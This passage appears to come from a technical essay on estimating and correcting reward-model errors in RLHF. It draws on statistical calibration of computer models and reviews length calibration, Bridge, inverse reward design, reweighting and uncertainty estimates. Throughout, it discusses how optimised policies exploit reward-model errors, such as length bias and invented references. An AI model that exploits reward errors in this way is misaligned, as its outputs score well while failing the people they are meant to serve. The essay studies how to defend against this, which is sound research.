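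The method is easiest to follow with direct ratings, because a comparison only reveals the difference between two discrepancies. Suppose people rate a group of similar responses on the same scale as the reward model, and on average their ratings are 0.8 below its scores. The error variance of this average is 0.25. The prior for δ has mean 0, variance 1 and correlation exp(−d²/2). If k is the correlation between the rated group and a response at distance d, then

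mean of δ = −0.8 × k / (1 + 0.25)

variance of δ = 1 − k² / (1 + 0.25)

| Distance from the rated group | Mean of δ | Variance of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.64 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

For the rated group itself, the estimate is four-fifths of the observed gap, because some of the gap may be noise. At a distance of 1, the correction is smaller and much less certain. At a distance of 3, the ratings provide almost no information, so the mean and variance are nearly those of the prior. The variance correctly reflects this uncertainty, but the score goes uncorrected.

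A chooser who looks only at the mean can do worse with the correction than without it. Three responses that all score 2, at distances of 0, 1 and 3 from the rated group, would have corrected scores of 1.36, 1.61 and 1.99. The correction therefore favours the third response, about which the ratings provide the least information. If people would rate that response 2 points below its score, the chooser has moved from a fairly good response to a worthless one. This would happen often under strong optimisation, because ratings of high-scoring responses tend to reveal overestimates, and each correction makes unrated responses look better by comparison.

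The variance can prevent this if the chooser uses it. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 0.47, −0.07 and −0.01, so the rated response wins. Subtracting one gives 0.91, 0.77 and 0.99, so the distant response still wins. The winner changes at about 1.15 standard deviations. This protection is limited because the variance never exceeds its prior value of 1, however distant the response is. If the reward model overrates some strange response by 10 points, a penalty of 2 will not stop an optimiser from choosing it. A developer who sets the prior variance to 1 in effect assumes that errors of 10 points never occur.

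Where people give ratings matters more than how many they give. Unlimited ratings at distance 0 would eliminate the noise, but at distance 3 the mean would still be −0.01 and the variance 1.00. An average rating of the same quality at distance 3 would cut the variance there from 1.00 to 0.20.

Distance is hard to define for text. In the machine example, the gap between two levels of effort is obvious. For chatbot responses, developers would probably measure the distance between the vectors of numbers that a language model uses to represent them. An answer with a real reference and one with an invented reference may have very similar vectors. The Gaussian process would then give both nearly the same correction with high confidence, much as all the models in an ensemble can give the same wrong answer when they share an error.

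### Why the data cannot separate θ from δ

O'Hagan explains why the posterior for θ missed the true efficiency. For any value of θ, the model matches reality exactly if the discrepancy function equals reality minus the simulation. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work, which fits an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 or an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.17. Even unlimited data would determine only the sum of the simulation and the discrepancy. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, or confounding.

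The same holds for rewards. Adding any amount h to a response's score and subtracting h from its discrepancy leaves its utility and all its preference probabilities unchanged.

Confounding is largely harmless where developers have data, provided they only use the sum of the two terms. Away from the data, a zero-mean δ returns to zero, so the prediction comes to depend on the fitted simulation alone. At an effort of 20, far beyond any data, the simulation predicts 13 units of work with an efficiency of 0.65 and 10 with an efficiency of 0.5, while the real machine does 6.5. Two ways of splitting the sum can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree badly on the unfamiliar responses that an optimised policy produces.

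The prior then determines the split. Overstall and McGree (2021), in *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models*, describe a result by Rui Tuo and Jeff Wu for a simplified case without noise. As data accumulate, the Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate of θ converges to the value that gives the smallest discrepancy. The kernel determines how the size of the discrepancy is measured, so two statisticians who choose different kernels can settle on different values of θ, and more data will not resolve the difference. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, attributes the problem to the method leaving θ undefined and says this makes the posterior too broad.

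How much this matters depends on the kind of parameter. A physical parameter, like the machine's efficiency, has a true value that people want to know. A tuning parameter has no meaning outside the model, and any value will do if the predictions are good. The weights of a neural reward model are tuning parameters. Two networks with different weights can even match on the score of every response, for instance if they contain the same internal units in a different order. So some of the remedies statisticians have proposed solve a problem that reward models don't have.

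### Informative priors

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency by building knowledge of friction into the prior for δ. The same data had not been enough with a generic prior. They required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, where there is no work to lose to friction, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could make these weak assumptions without any measurements.

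People can have well-founded beliefs about a reward model's discrepancy, whereas a prior on its weights would mean little. Suppose a developer is sure that padding an answer with repetition never makes it better. If padding raises the answer's score by 2, the discrepancy must fall by at least 2. This constraint holds even at lengths that no labeller has seen, so unlike the generic prior, it corrects scores far from the data. When an exact checker shows that a mathematical answer is wrong, the developer also knows its utility without asking anyone. But the prior can only cover failures that somebody has thought of, and optimisation often finds others.

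A cruder prior only limits the size of δ. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) describes methods that keep only the parameter settings whose predictions fall within some tolerance of the data. *Introduction to the calibration of computer models*, a later talk by Wilkinson, shows that one such method amounts to assuming that all discrepancies within the tolerance are equally likely and larger ones are impossible. A developer could similarly keep several reward models that fit the data within a tolerance, and treat a response as doubtful when their scores for it differ widely. But the developer would still set the tolerance using data on familiar responses, and errors may be larger on unfamiliar ones.

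### L2 calibration

Another remedy is to define θ. L2 calibration, which Tuo and Wu proposed in 2015, defines it as the value that minimises the average squared gap between the simulation and reality over a chosen range of inputs. With enough data, the estimate converges to this value regardless of the kernel.

For the machine, the L2 target over efforts from 0.1 to 4 is about 0.565, the value that ordinary regression approaches in the table. Defining the parameter as the L2 target makes this value correct, although it was wrong as an estimate of efficiency. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, call this definition perfect for tuning parameters but object to it for physical ones, because the L2 target may be far from the true physical value.

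By that standard, L2 calibration suits a neural reward model because it measures error in the scores rather than the weights. Ordinary reward-model training already has a similar target. Overstall and McGree explain that fitting a wrong model by likelihood leads to the parameters whose predicted distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence. For the Bradley-Terry model, these parameters give the scores whose preference probabilities best match people's choices over the training pairs.

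However, the definition depends on the inputs. The machine's L2 target is about 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. A reward model's target also changes when the policy changes, which is why Ackermann and colleagues reweighted their comparisons.

There are also Bayesian versions, which express uncertainty about the target. Xie and Xu (2018), in *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models*, place the Gaussian process on reality itself and find the best θ for each function drawn from its posterior. They prove that the resulting distribution for θ becomes normal as data accumulate. With a reward model, each draw would require training another network. Overstall and McGree avoid this by replacing the likelihood with a loss function, so that a parameter's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × loss), where n is the number of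 observations. The scale of the loss is arbitrary, and doubling it makes the posterior narrower without any new evidence, so they derive two ways of setting it.

### Orthogonal discrepancy

At the L2 target, no small change in θ can reduce the average squared gap. The remaining discrepancy is therefore orthogonal to the effect of any such change, meaning the two are uncorrelated over the inputs. Wilkinson describes the idea as "we shouldn't correct errors the computer model can fix". Plumlee builds orthogonality into the Gaussian process, so the prior only allows discrepancies that satisfy it.

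In the machine example, changing θ adds a multiple of x to the predicted work. An orthogonal discrepancy therefore cannot include an overall upward or downward trend through the origin, so any such trend is absorbed into the estimate of θ. Friction produces such a trend, so the method again estimates θ at about 0.565.

Orthogonal Gaussian process priors may have little benefit in practice. Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026) compared them with ordinary Gaussian process priors in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* and got very similar results in their examples. They add that this similarity doesn't mean the confounding has gone.

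The orthogonality condition is hard to apply to a large neural network. Small changes to its billions of weights can usually produce almost any pattern of score changes on a few thousand labelled responses. If they can produce every pattern, the network can fit its own residuals, and the only discrepancy orthogonal to all the patterns on those responses is zero. The condition becomes useful if developers freeze most of the network and adjust only its final layer, which combines a few thousand internal features into a score. An orthogonal discrepancy is then one that no reweighting of those features would help to predict. An error that the features don't capture at all, such as one caused by a fake reference that looks real, would belong to δ.

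### Modular fitting

The simplest remedy is to fit the two terms one after the other. Wilkinson and Lanyon describe a version that first chooses θ to minimise the prediction error, ignoring δ, and then estimates δ by regression on the residuals. Because θ is fixed before δ is estimated, the two terms can no longer trade off against each other.

With θ fixed at 0.565, the machine's discrepancy δ is +0.05 at an effort of 2 and −0.09 at an effort of 4. The model's prediction plus δ is correct at both points, but anyone who interpreted δ as the effect of friction would conclude that friction helps the machine at low effort. Wilkinson and Lanyon's rule of thumb is that a discrepancy term can correct a model's predictions, but correcting inferences about its parameters is much harder. A developer who cares only about the scores can accept that limitation.

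Modular fitting is therefore the most natural choice for a neural reward model. Once the network is frozen, δ is exactly human utility minus that network's score, and nobody has to interpret the weights. Estimating δ requires fresh labels, because a large network can fit its training comparisons so closely that its errors on them understate its errors on new responses. Treating θ as known also leaves out a source of uncertainty. Another training run on the same data could produce a network that scores unfamiliar responses differently, and the variance of δ around the first network would not include this unless the prior allowed for it.

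Developers may also want to know where a correction is necessary. Soleimani and colleagues treat each measurement as coming either from the simulation alone or from the simulation plus δ, and estimate which is more plausible in each part of the input range. Applied to a frozen reward model, this might show that its scores need correction for medical advice but not for recipes. The method assumes that the simulation is linear or nearly linear in θ, which is true of a frozen network with an adjustable scale factor. The simulation alone is the special case where δ is zero, so the data may not be enough to distinguish the two.

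Wilkinson and Lanyon mention a simpler sign that a model is wrong. Fitting it to different parts of the data can give incompatible answers, as it did for the machine in the three ranges of effort. Developers could check for this by training one reward model on comparisons from an early policy and another on comparisons from a late one, then scoring the same responses with both. Large disagreements would suggest a discrepancy, although scarce data could also cause them.

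### Extrapolation

Most of these remedies don't solve the original problem with unfamiliar inputs. Li and Xiong (2022) try to recover the true physical parameter by splitting the discrepancy into two parts. One part remains even at the true θ, and the other grows in proportion to the error in θ. The statistician can separate the parts using the data only by fixing in advance the first part's average over some region of the inputs. Li and Xiong suggest setting this average to zero by default, or choosing a region where the simulation is known to be accurate.

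In the machine example, the efficiency estimate depends heavily on that choice. Setting the average to zero over efforts from 0 to 4 gives an estimate of 0.575. Setting it to zero over efforts from 0 to 0.5, where friction is slight, gives 0.64, close to the true 0.65. The second estimate is better because it uses knowledge of where the simulation is accurate.

Xiong and a different Li extended the method in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026). They add a term for cases where the second part of the discrepancy is not simply proportional to the error in θ, and they estimate everything in a Bayesian way. They applied the method to the multilayer mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of making computer chips. Their model accurately predicted how the mirrors respond to temperatures far above those in the training data, and did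 significantly better than existing calibration methods. They attribute this to more accurate physical parameters, which keep the calibrated simulation closer to the real process.

Accurate parameters do not guarantee an accurate forecast. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work, but the simulation predicts 3.9 with the true efficiency of 0.65 and 3.4 with the wrong value of 0.565. The true value gives the worse forecast because friction grows with effort. An accurate forecast also needs the right δ beyond the range of the data, and O'Hagan describes the prior knowledge this requires as "seriously challenging" to obtain.

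This method is less likely to work for a reward model. The mirror simulation is based on physics, some of which still applies at higher temperatures. A neural network's weights have no true values to recover, and no known law connects its scores for ordinary answers to human judgements of very unusual ones. Developers could still meaningfully fix the average discrepancy over a trusted group of responses, such as answers that experts have rated or an exact checker has verified, but this would only set the general level of the correction. To learn the discrepancy for the responses that a policy now produces, they would need human ratings of those responses or a reliable prior belief about them.

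## Methods that model the gap between scores and human judgements

New human ratings are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate the gap between scores and human judgements from very few labels or from other information. Post-hoc reward calibration relies on an assumption about features such as answer length. Bridge uses a small set of human labels, inverse reward design uses knowledge of the situations a designer had in mind, and off-policy correction uses the policy's probabilities.

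### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, split a reward model's score into two parts:

score = calibrated reward + bias(c)

Here c is a measurable feature of the response, such as its length in characters, and the bias is a discrepancy term restricted to that one known feature. The method estimates the bias from a batch of responses that the reward model has already scored, without human labels. For length, it computes the average score at each length and subtracts it from the score of each response, leaving how far that response scores above or below others of similar length.

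The simplest version averages the scores of all responses within a fixed distance in length. A more careful version uses locally weighted regression. To estimate the average score at 1,000 characters, it fits a straight line to the scores of a set fraction of the responses, those closest to that length. Each response has the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from 1,000 characters and D is the distance of the farthest response included. The weight falls from 1 at 1,000 characters to 0.67 at half the distance D and zero at D. The procedure then refits the line several times, giving less weight to scores far from it, so that a few unusual scores have little effect on the estimate. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

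Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table shows changes in the benchmark score, an average of accuracy over four categories:

| Correction | Average gain (points) | Worst change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.001 per character | 2.18 | −1.76 |
| Local average | 2.29 | −2.73 |
| Locally weighted regression | 2.93 | −1.03 |
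| Fixed penalty, then regression | 3.11 | −1.02 |

The 3.11-point gain in the paper's abstract therefore comes from combining two corrections, and the crude penalty alone achieves 70% of it. The penalty is less dependable than regression because reward models use different scales. In another test, the penalty lowered one model's rank correlation with a human ranking of chatbots from 0.905 to 0.641, while regression lowered it only to 0.882. Applying the regression to formatting (the number of headings, lists and bold phrases) instead of length raised the benchmark score by 1.86 points on average.

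They also used the calibrated scores to train language models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they took five responses from a language model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They then trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't need a reinforcement learning stage. With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, the win rate against a fixed baseline was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with the length penalty and 51.4% with regression. Responses averaged 1,967 characters before training, 2,404 after training on the original scores and 1,867 after training on the regression-calibrated scores. Across four combinations of language model and reward model, regression raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original scores and by 1 to 4 points over the length penalty.

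GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the benchmark adjusts its win rates for length. This favours the method, which removes much the same effect. Eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following provide a more independent test. Llama's average on them fell from 62.7 to 60.5 after training on the original reward scores, but only to 61.9 after training on the calibrated ones.

### When length and quality go together

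The correction assumes that true quality does not vary with length on average, which cannot be tested from scores alone. Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.5 points of true quality and the reward model adds 0.3 points of bias. The average score then rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, and the regression treats the whole increase as bias.

This can reverse a correct ranking. Under these assumptions, an average 100-word answer has a quality of 0.5 and a score of 0.8, and an average 300-word answer has a quality of 1.5 and a score of 2.4. A 300-word answer with a quality of 1.3 and a score of 2.2 is slightly below average for its length, so its calibrated score is −0.2, while the average 100-word answer gets 0. The short answer now ranks first, although its quality is 0.8 lower.

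Conversely, the regression removes too little bias when longer answers are worse. If padding lowers quality by 0.5 per 100 words and the reward model's length bias adds 0.8, the average score rises by only 0.3. The regression subtracts that 0.3 and leaves a bias of 0.5, which a policy can still exploit.

A comparison with human votes suggests that the assumption is only partly right. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank language models, and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Regression raised the rank correlation for six reward models and lowered it for two, in one case from 0.868 to 0.822. The correlation rose for all eight when they used a version of Chatbot Arena's ranking that statistically removes the effect of length. The correction therefore works best when the human ranking also excludes that effect. They suggest subtracting only part of the estimated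 bias where the assumption fails, but choosing how much to subtract requires evidence of how much people value length.

Errors unrelated to the chosen feature remain. An answer with an invented reference keeps its inflated score if its length is ordinary.

### Bridge and the shared latent score

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use human labels to estimate which features matter and in which direction. They designed their method, Bridge, for language models that developers prompt to act as judges, but the same equation could apply to reward-model scores:

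judge's score = s × human score + γ · x

The vector x lists features of the response, such as length or the amount of bold text. The coefficients γ give the effect of each feature on the judge beyond its effect on people, and s is a scale factor. Both scores are latent, meaning not directly observed.

Ordinal regression connects a latent score to the ratings people actually give. It divides the scale with cutoffs and adds random noise, so that a higher score makes higher ratings more likely. Suppose a comparison of A and B can end in a win for A, a tie or a win for B, with cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5. If the latent score is 1, in favour of B, then

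P(A wins) = sigmoid(−0.5 − 1) = 18%

P(B wins) = 1 − sigmoid(0.5 − 1) = 62%

and the remaining 20% is the chance of a tie. Ratings from one to five work the same way with four cutoffs.

A single human label says little about the human score behind it. A judge model provides more information, because developers can read its probability for each rating from its output, or sample its verdict 50 times and count. Maia Polo and colleagues convert these probabilities back into a latent score, a step they call the logit trick. With only two outcomes, the latent score is the logarithm of the odds, so a judge that favours B with 90% probability has a score of 2.2. They then fit an ordinary ordinal regression to the human labels, using

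human score = (judge's score − γ · x) / s

If s is 2 and the features make no difference, the judge's score of 2.2 becomes a human score of 1.1, and the chance that a person prefers B falls from 90% to 75%. If the judge also undervalues length and B is the shorter answer, so that γ · x is 0.5, the human score falls to 0.85 and the chance to 70%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 2,780 rated responses from BigGen Bench, a benchmark with detailed scoring rubrics, and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge predicted human judgements more accurately than the raw judges, with better calibrated probabilities and lower cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the human label). These runs used only the scale factor and the cutoffs, with no features. For ratings of single responses, such a correction preserves the order of the judge's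 scores, so it would not change which response best-of-n sampling selects. Adding features brought smaller improvements.

The features reveal systematic differences between judges and people. On Chatbot Arena, an increase of one standard deviation in length lowered all six judges' scores relative to people's, by amounts ranging from 0.54 for GPT-4.1 to 2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. All six also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text. On technical questions alone, the differences were not statistically significant, though the sample was small.

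Maia Polo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 favours length less than people do. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who treat GPT-4's preference for long answers as a bias to remove. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the disagreement with earlier work to that work's use of averages for whole systems instead of individual responses. Both findings could also be true if the judge favours long answers but people favour them even more, in which case removing the judge's entire preference for length would widen the gap. This does not show that length correction is wrong for reward models, because none of the six judges was an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.

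Bridge is less reliable at explaining why a judge differs from people. When Maia Polo and colleagues subtracted a formatting feature from a judge's scores, the estimated coefficient changed by exactly the right amount, but this bias had the form that Bridge assumes. When they prompted the judge to mark down answers with headers, the coefficient was −1.0 for headers, with a standard error of 0.7, and −3.1 for lists. They note that the judge tended to mark down lists whichever feature the prompt named.

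Bridge can correct only for features on its list. It would miss invented references unless a feature measured whether references were real. Its linear form could also cause problems under optimisation. If γ is −1 for length and s is 1, the correction adds a point for every standard deviation of length, without limit. A policy trained on the corrected score could gain five points by writing answers five standard deviations longer than average, far beyond the lengths for which people's preferences support the correction.

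### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function written by hand as evidence about the true one, valid mainly for the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava and doesn't think to include lava in the reward. If the robot optimizes her reward as written, it may later drive through lava.

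The likelihood is

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(λ × V)

where V is the average true reward that the robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and λ reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Combining this with a prior gives a posterior distribution over true rewards.

Suppose, for example, that λ is 1 and Alice can state one of two rewards, "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". If she dislikes grass, the resulting routes are worth 5 and 3 to her, so she states "avoid grass" with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%. If she doesn't mind grass, the route that avoids it is worth only 4 because of the detour, and the direct route is worth 5, so she states "avoid grass" with probability 27%. Her stating "avoid grass" therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by 3.3. But lava affects no route on the training maps, so her statement is equally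 probable whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it, and the posterior for lava is the same as the prior.

The exact calculation takes a lot of compute because the normalising constant covers every reward the designer could have stated, and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards. Another works out how the robot would behave in the training environment under the stated reward and treats that behaviour as demonstrations by Alice, with λ acting as the number of demonstrations.

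The robot draws several reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst case. If it maximised expected reward instead, it would be planning with the posterior mean, and its uncertainty about the reward would not affect its choice. Suppose a direct route loses 4 points, before counting the one cell of lava it crosses, and a detour loses 7. In three posterior samples, the lava is worth +2, 0 and −10, so the direct route is worth −2, −4 or −14. Its average of −6.7 is better than the detour's −7, but its worst case of −14 is lower, so the robot takes the detour.

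This rule needs a common reference point for the sampled rewards. If one of two actions has a value of zero under every sampled reward, a worst-case planner will choose it unless the other is better under all of them, but the zero point is usually arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in the training environment. Any worst-case rule that combines several reward models has the same problem, because Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's rewards for each prompt.

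Experiments with the method measured how often a robot entered lava on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In both conditions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. When the two sensors disagreed about a cell, the cautious robot headed for a target that both recognised.

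Two harder conditions removed the indicators and gave the robot 50 noisy measurements of each cell. When the designer fitted a reward directly to the measurements, the results were similar to those in the simpler conditions. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then attached the reward to its output, all methods entered lava more often. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava cell as a target. A reward model could similarly reward invented references if its internal features do not distinguish them from real ones.

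Inverse reward design also misses errors within the situations the designer considered, because it assumes that the stated reward produces good behaviour there. If a reward model is used as the stated reward, the method would treat the crowdworkers' liking for broken web links as a genuine preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their error model does not allow for systematic mistakes by the designer, and that the true reward must be close to one of the linear functions the prior covers. The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar dangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

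### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues address a gap that grows as the policy moves away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. In the reweighting method described earlier, each old comparison of responses A and B receives the weight

weight = [p_now(A) × p_now(B)] / [p_start(A) × p_start(B)]

where p_start and p_now are the probabilities that the initial and current policies assign to a response. If the current policy is four times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison counts twice. Nobody needs to label anything new, because the method assumes that people's preference between the same two responses has not changed. Training then minimises the weighted Bradley-Terry loss.

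With unlimited data, the refitted model provably converges to the lowest loss that the network can achieve on the current policy's responses. With limited data, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. The sampling part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a largest weight of 100 requires 10,000 times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 to keep that part the same. Language models easily produce much larger weights. If the current policy makes every word-piece of two 50-piece responses 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000.

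To control this, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights in their language-model experiments by capping the ratio at 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. This leaves very little of the reweighting. No comparison can have a weight above 1.0023, and one whose two responses are jointly e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of about 0.90. They use full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward network. There the method came close to the best possible policy after three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

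For language models, they refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and started measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. A larger reward model provided both the preference labels and the final verdicts. Besides the summarisation result reported earlier, they obtained these win rates against reference answers:

| Policy and task | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
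|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Each row comes from a single training run. The gain for Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, because standard training did worse with it than with the smaller 1B model. Direct Preference Optimization reached 64.8% on the same task. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the larger reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Three rounds took 653 minutes of training, compared with 549 for the standard method.

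It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. In the single runs behind the two-thirds figure mentioned earlier, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the KL reference alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Its lead of 1 to 4 points over moving the KL reference alone could be due to chance, since repeated runs of standard training had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Changing the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03 had no consistent effect. A run that refitted the reward model with equal weights would have been a useful comparison. Even without reweighting, a newly trained network may make different errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first network's errors might lose its advantage.

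Even with full weights, the method could only change how much each existing comparison counts. If a policy produces a new style that appears in none of them, there is no relevant comparison to give more weight to. Reweighting also leaves any labelling mistakes in the data.

### Which methods faced optimisation

Only Ackermann and colleagues tested their method with sustained reinforcement learning of language models, using up to 300,000 sampled responses in the main summarisation runs. Huang and colleagues also trained language models, but on pairs chosen from only five responses per prompt, which is much weaker selection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a planner optimise the inferred reward directly, but only on small grid maps. Maia Polo and colleagues' method, Bridge, is the only one of the four that estimates the gap from human labels. They measured its agreement with human labels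 but did not optimise anything against the corrected scores. None of the four studies asked people to judge the output of an optimised policy.

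## Estimating reward uncertainty and using it in training

Developers could also leave a reward model's scores uncorrected, estimate how uncertain each one is, and lower the reward when the uncertainty is high. An ordinary reward model provides no such estimate. A Bradley-Terry probability of 75% means that people would choose one response over another 75% of the time if both scores were right, but it doesn't measure how likely the scores are to be right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the formula amounts to adding logistic noise with a fixed scale of 1 to the score difference. The noise is therefore the same for two ordinary recipes as for two responses unlike anything in the training data.

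The methods below replace the single score with a distribution. The spread of this distribution can come from limited data, label noise or discrepancy, and a penalty should treat these sources differently. For example, if people disagree about a response, we may still know its average appeal precisely, and then penalizing it would serve no purpose.

### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate reward uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) usually uses five models, trained on the same comparisons with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. The models should give similar scores where the comparisons determine the score, and differ more where it depends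 more on the seed. Each model is trained on the full dataset because training on less data makes the individual models worse.

Disagreement between ensemble members therefore reflects uncertainty from limited data, but probably understates that uncertainty because all five members start from the same pretrained network. Disagreement does not measure label noise. If people are split 60 to 40 over many similar pairs, every member learns a score difference of about 0.4, so the members agree. It also does not measure discrepancy, because a bias in the labels affects all five members alike.

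An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single model. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) reduce this by giving one network several scoring heads. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and each training example goes to one head at random. They first train an ordinary reward model with a single head, then train the several heads with a squared-error loss, which keeps their scores on a common scale. The drawback is that the heads share all their internal features.

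### The Laplace approximation

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from a single trained reward model. The model is fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which leave each large weight matrix fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 17 million. The Laplace approximation then turns the best-fitting adapter weights into a probability distribution.

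The calculation starts from the best fit, the weights that maximise the log-likelihood of the observed choices plus the logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The next quantity is the curvature at that point, which measures how quickly this sum falls as the weights move away from the best fit. A steep fall means that the comparisons rule out other weights. The third step approximates the posterior over weights by a Gaussian centred on the best fit, with

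covariance Σ = (curvature of the negative log-likelihood + prior precision)⁻¹

where the prior precision is one divided by the prior variance. The last step treats the score as a linear function of small changes in the weights. The score then has a Gaussian distribution too, centred on the original score, with

variance of the score = gᵀ Σ g

The vector g, the gradient, contains the amount by which the score changes per unit change in each weight.

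A reward model with one weight illustrates the result. Suppose the score is w times the length of the answer in hundreds of words, and the prior variance of w is 1. In each of 100 comparisons, one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and people choose the longer one 75 times. The best fit is w = 1.04, slightly below the value of log 3 ≈ 1.10 that the data would give without the prior. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the predicted probability of 74%, so the data add about 19.3 and the prior adds 1. The variance of w is the inverse of this total, 0.049, and its standard deviation is 0.22. A 100-word answer therefore scores 1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and a 1,000-word answer scores 10.4 with a standard deviation of 2.2.

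The long answer's score is more uncertain, as it should be, but subtracting two standard deviations still leaves it at 6.0, compared with 0.6 for the short answer. An optimiser using these cautious scores will therefore select the long answer even if people dislike answers of more than 300 words. Collecting 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions shrinks the standard deviation for the long answer to 0.23 without correcting this error.

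This is because a posterior over weights covers only functions that the network can represent, and gives weight only to those that the prior favours. Here those functions are all straight lines. A large network can also represent curves, but the Laplace approximation covers only functions close to a single best fit, so it captures uncertainty from limited data but misses discrepancy. It does not measure label noise either. If the 100 people had split evenly, the variance of w would have been 0.038, lower than before, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%.

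Uncertainty from limited data is clearest for features that the comparisons never tested. If a second weight multiplies the number of emojis, and no training response contains any, that weight's variance stays at its prior value.

Yang and colleagues also combine the approximation with ensembles. They average the members' scores and, assuming independent errors, divide the sum of the n variances by n². If five members each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.2. But the errors of models trained on the same labels are probably not independent, and the formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' best fits, which Coste and colleagues measure.

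### Bayesian last layers

A simpler version keeps every layer of the network fixed except the last, which multiplies a vector of features by a vector of weights. The gradient of the score is then the feature vector, so the variance needs no linear approximation of the network. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that computing the variance takes one pass through the network and a matrix multiplication. The number of multiplications in that second step grows with the square of the number of features. For 4,096 features, it is about 17 million, compared with billions in the pass through the network.

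The covariance shows which differences between responses the comparisons have tested. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) builds it from the difference between the two responses' feature vectors in each comparison. Comparisons reduce uncertainty only in directions in which the two responses differ. In the earlier example, labellers never compared answers based on web search with answers from memory, so a feature that marks the use of search has a difference of zero in every pair. Its weight keeps the full prior variance, showing that the gap between the two groups is unknown.

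Like a Gaussian process over such features, this method works only if the features distinguish the responses in question, such as answers with real references and answers with invented ones. Like the Laplace approximation, it captures uncertainty from limited data, given the features, but not uncertainty from label noise or discrepancy.

### The probabilistic uncertain reward model

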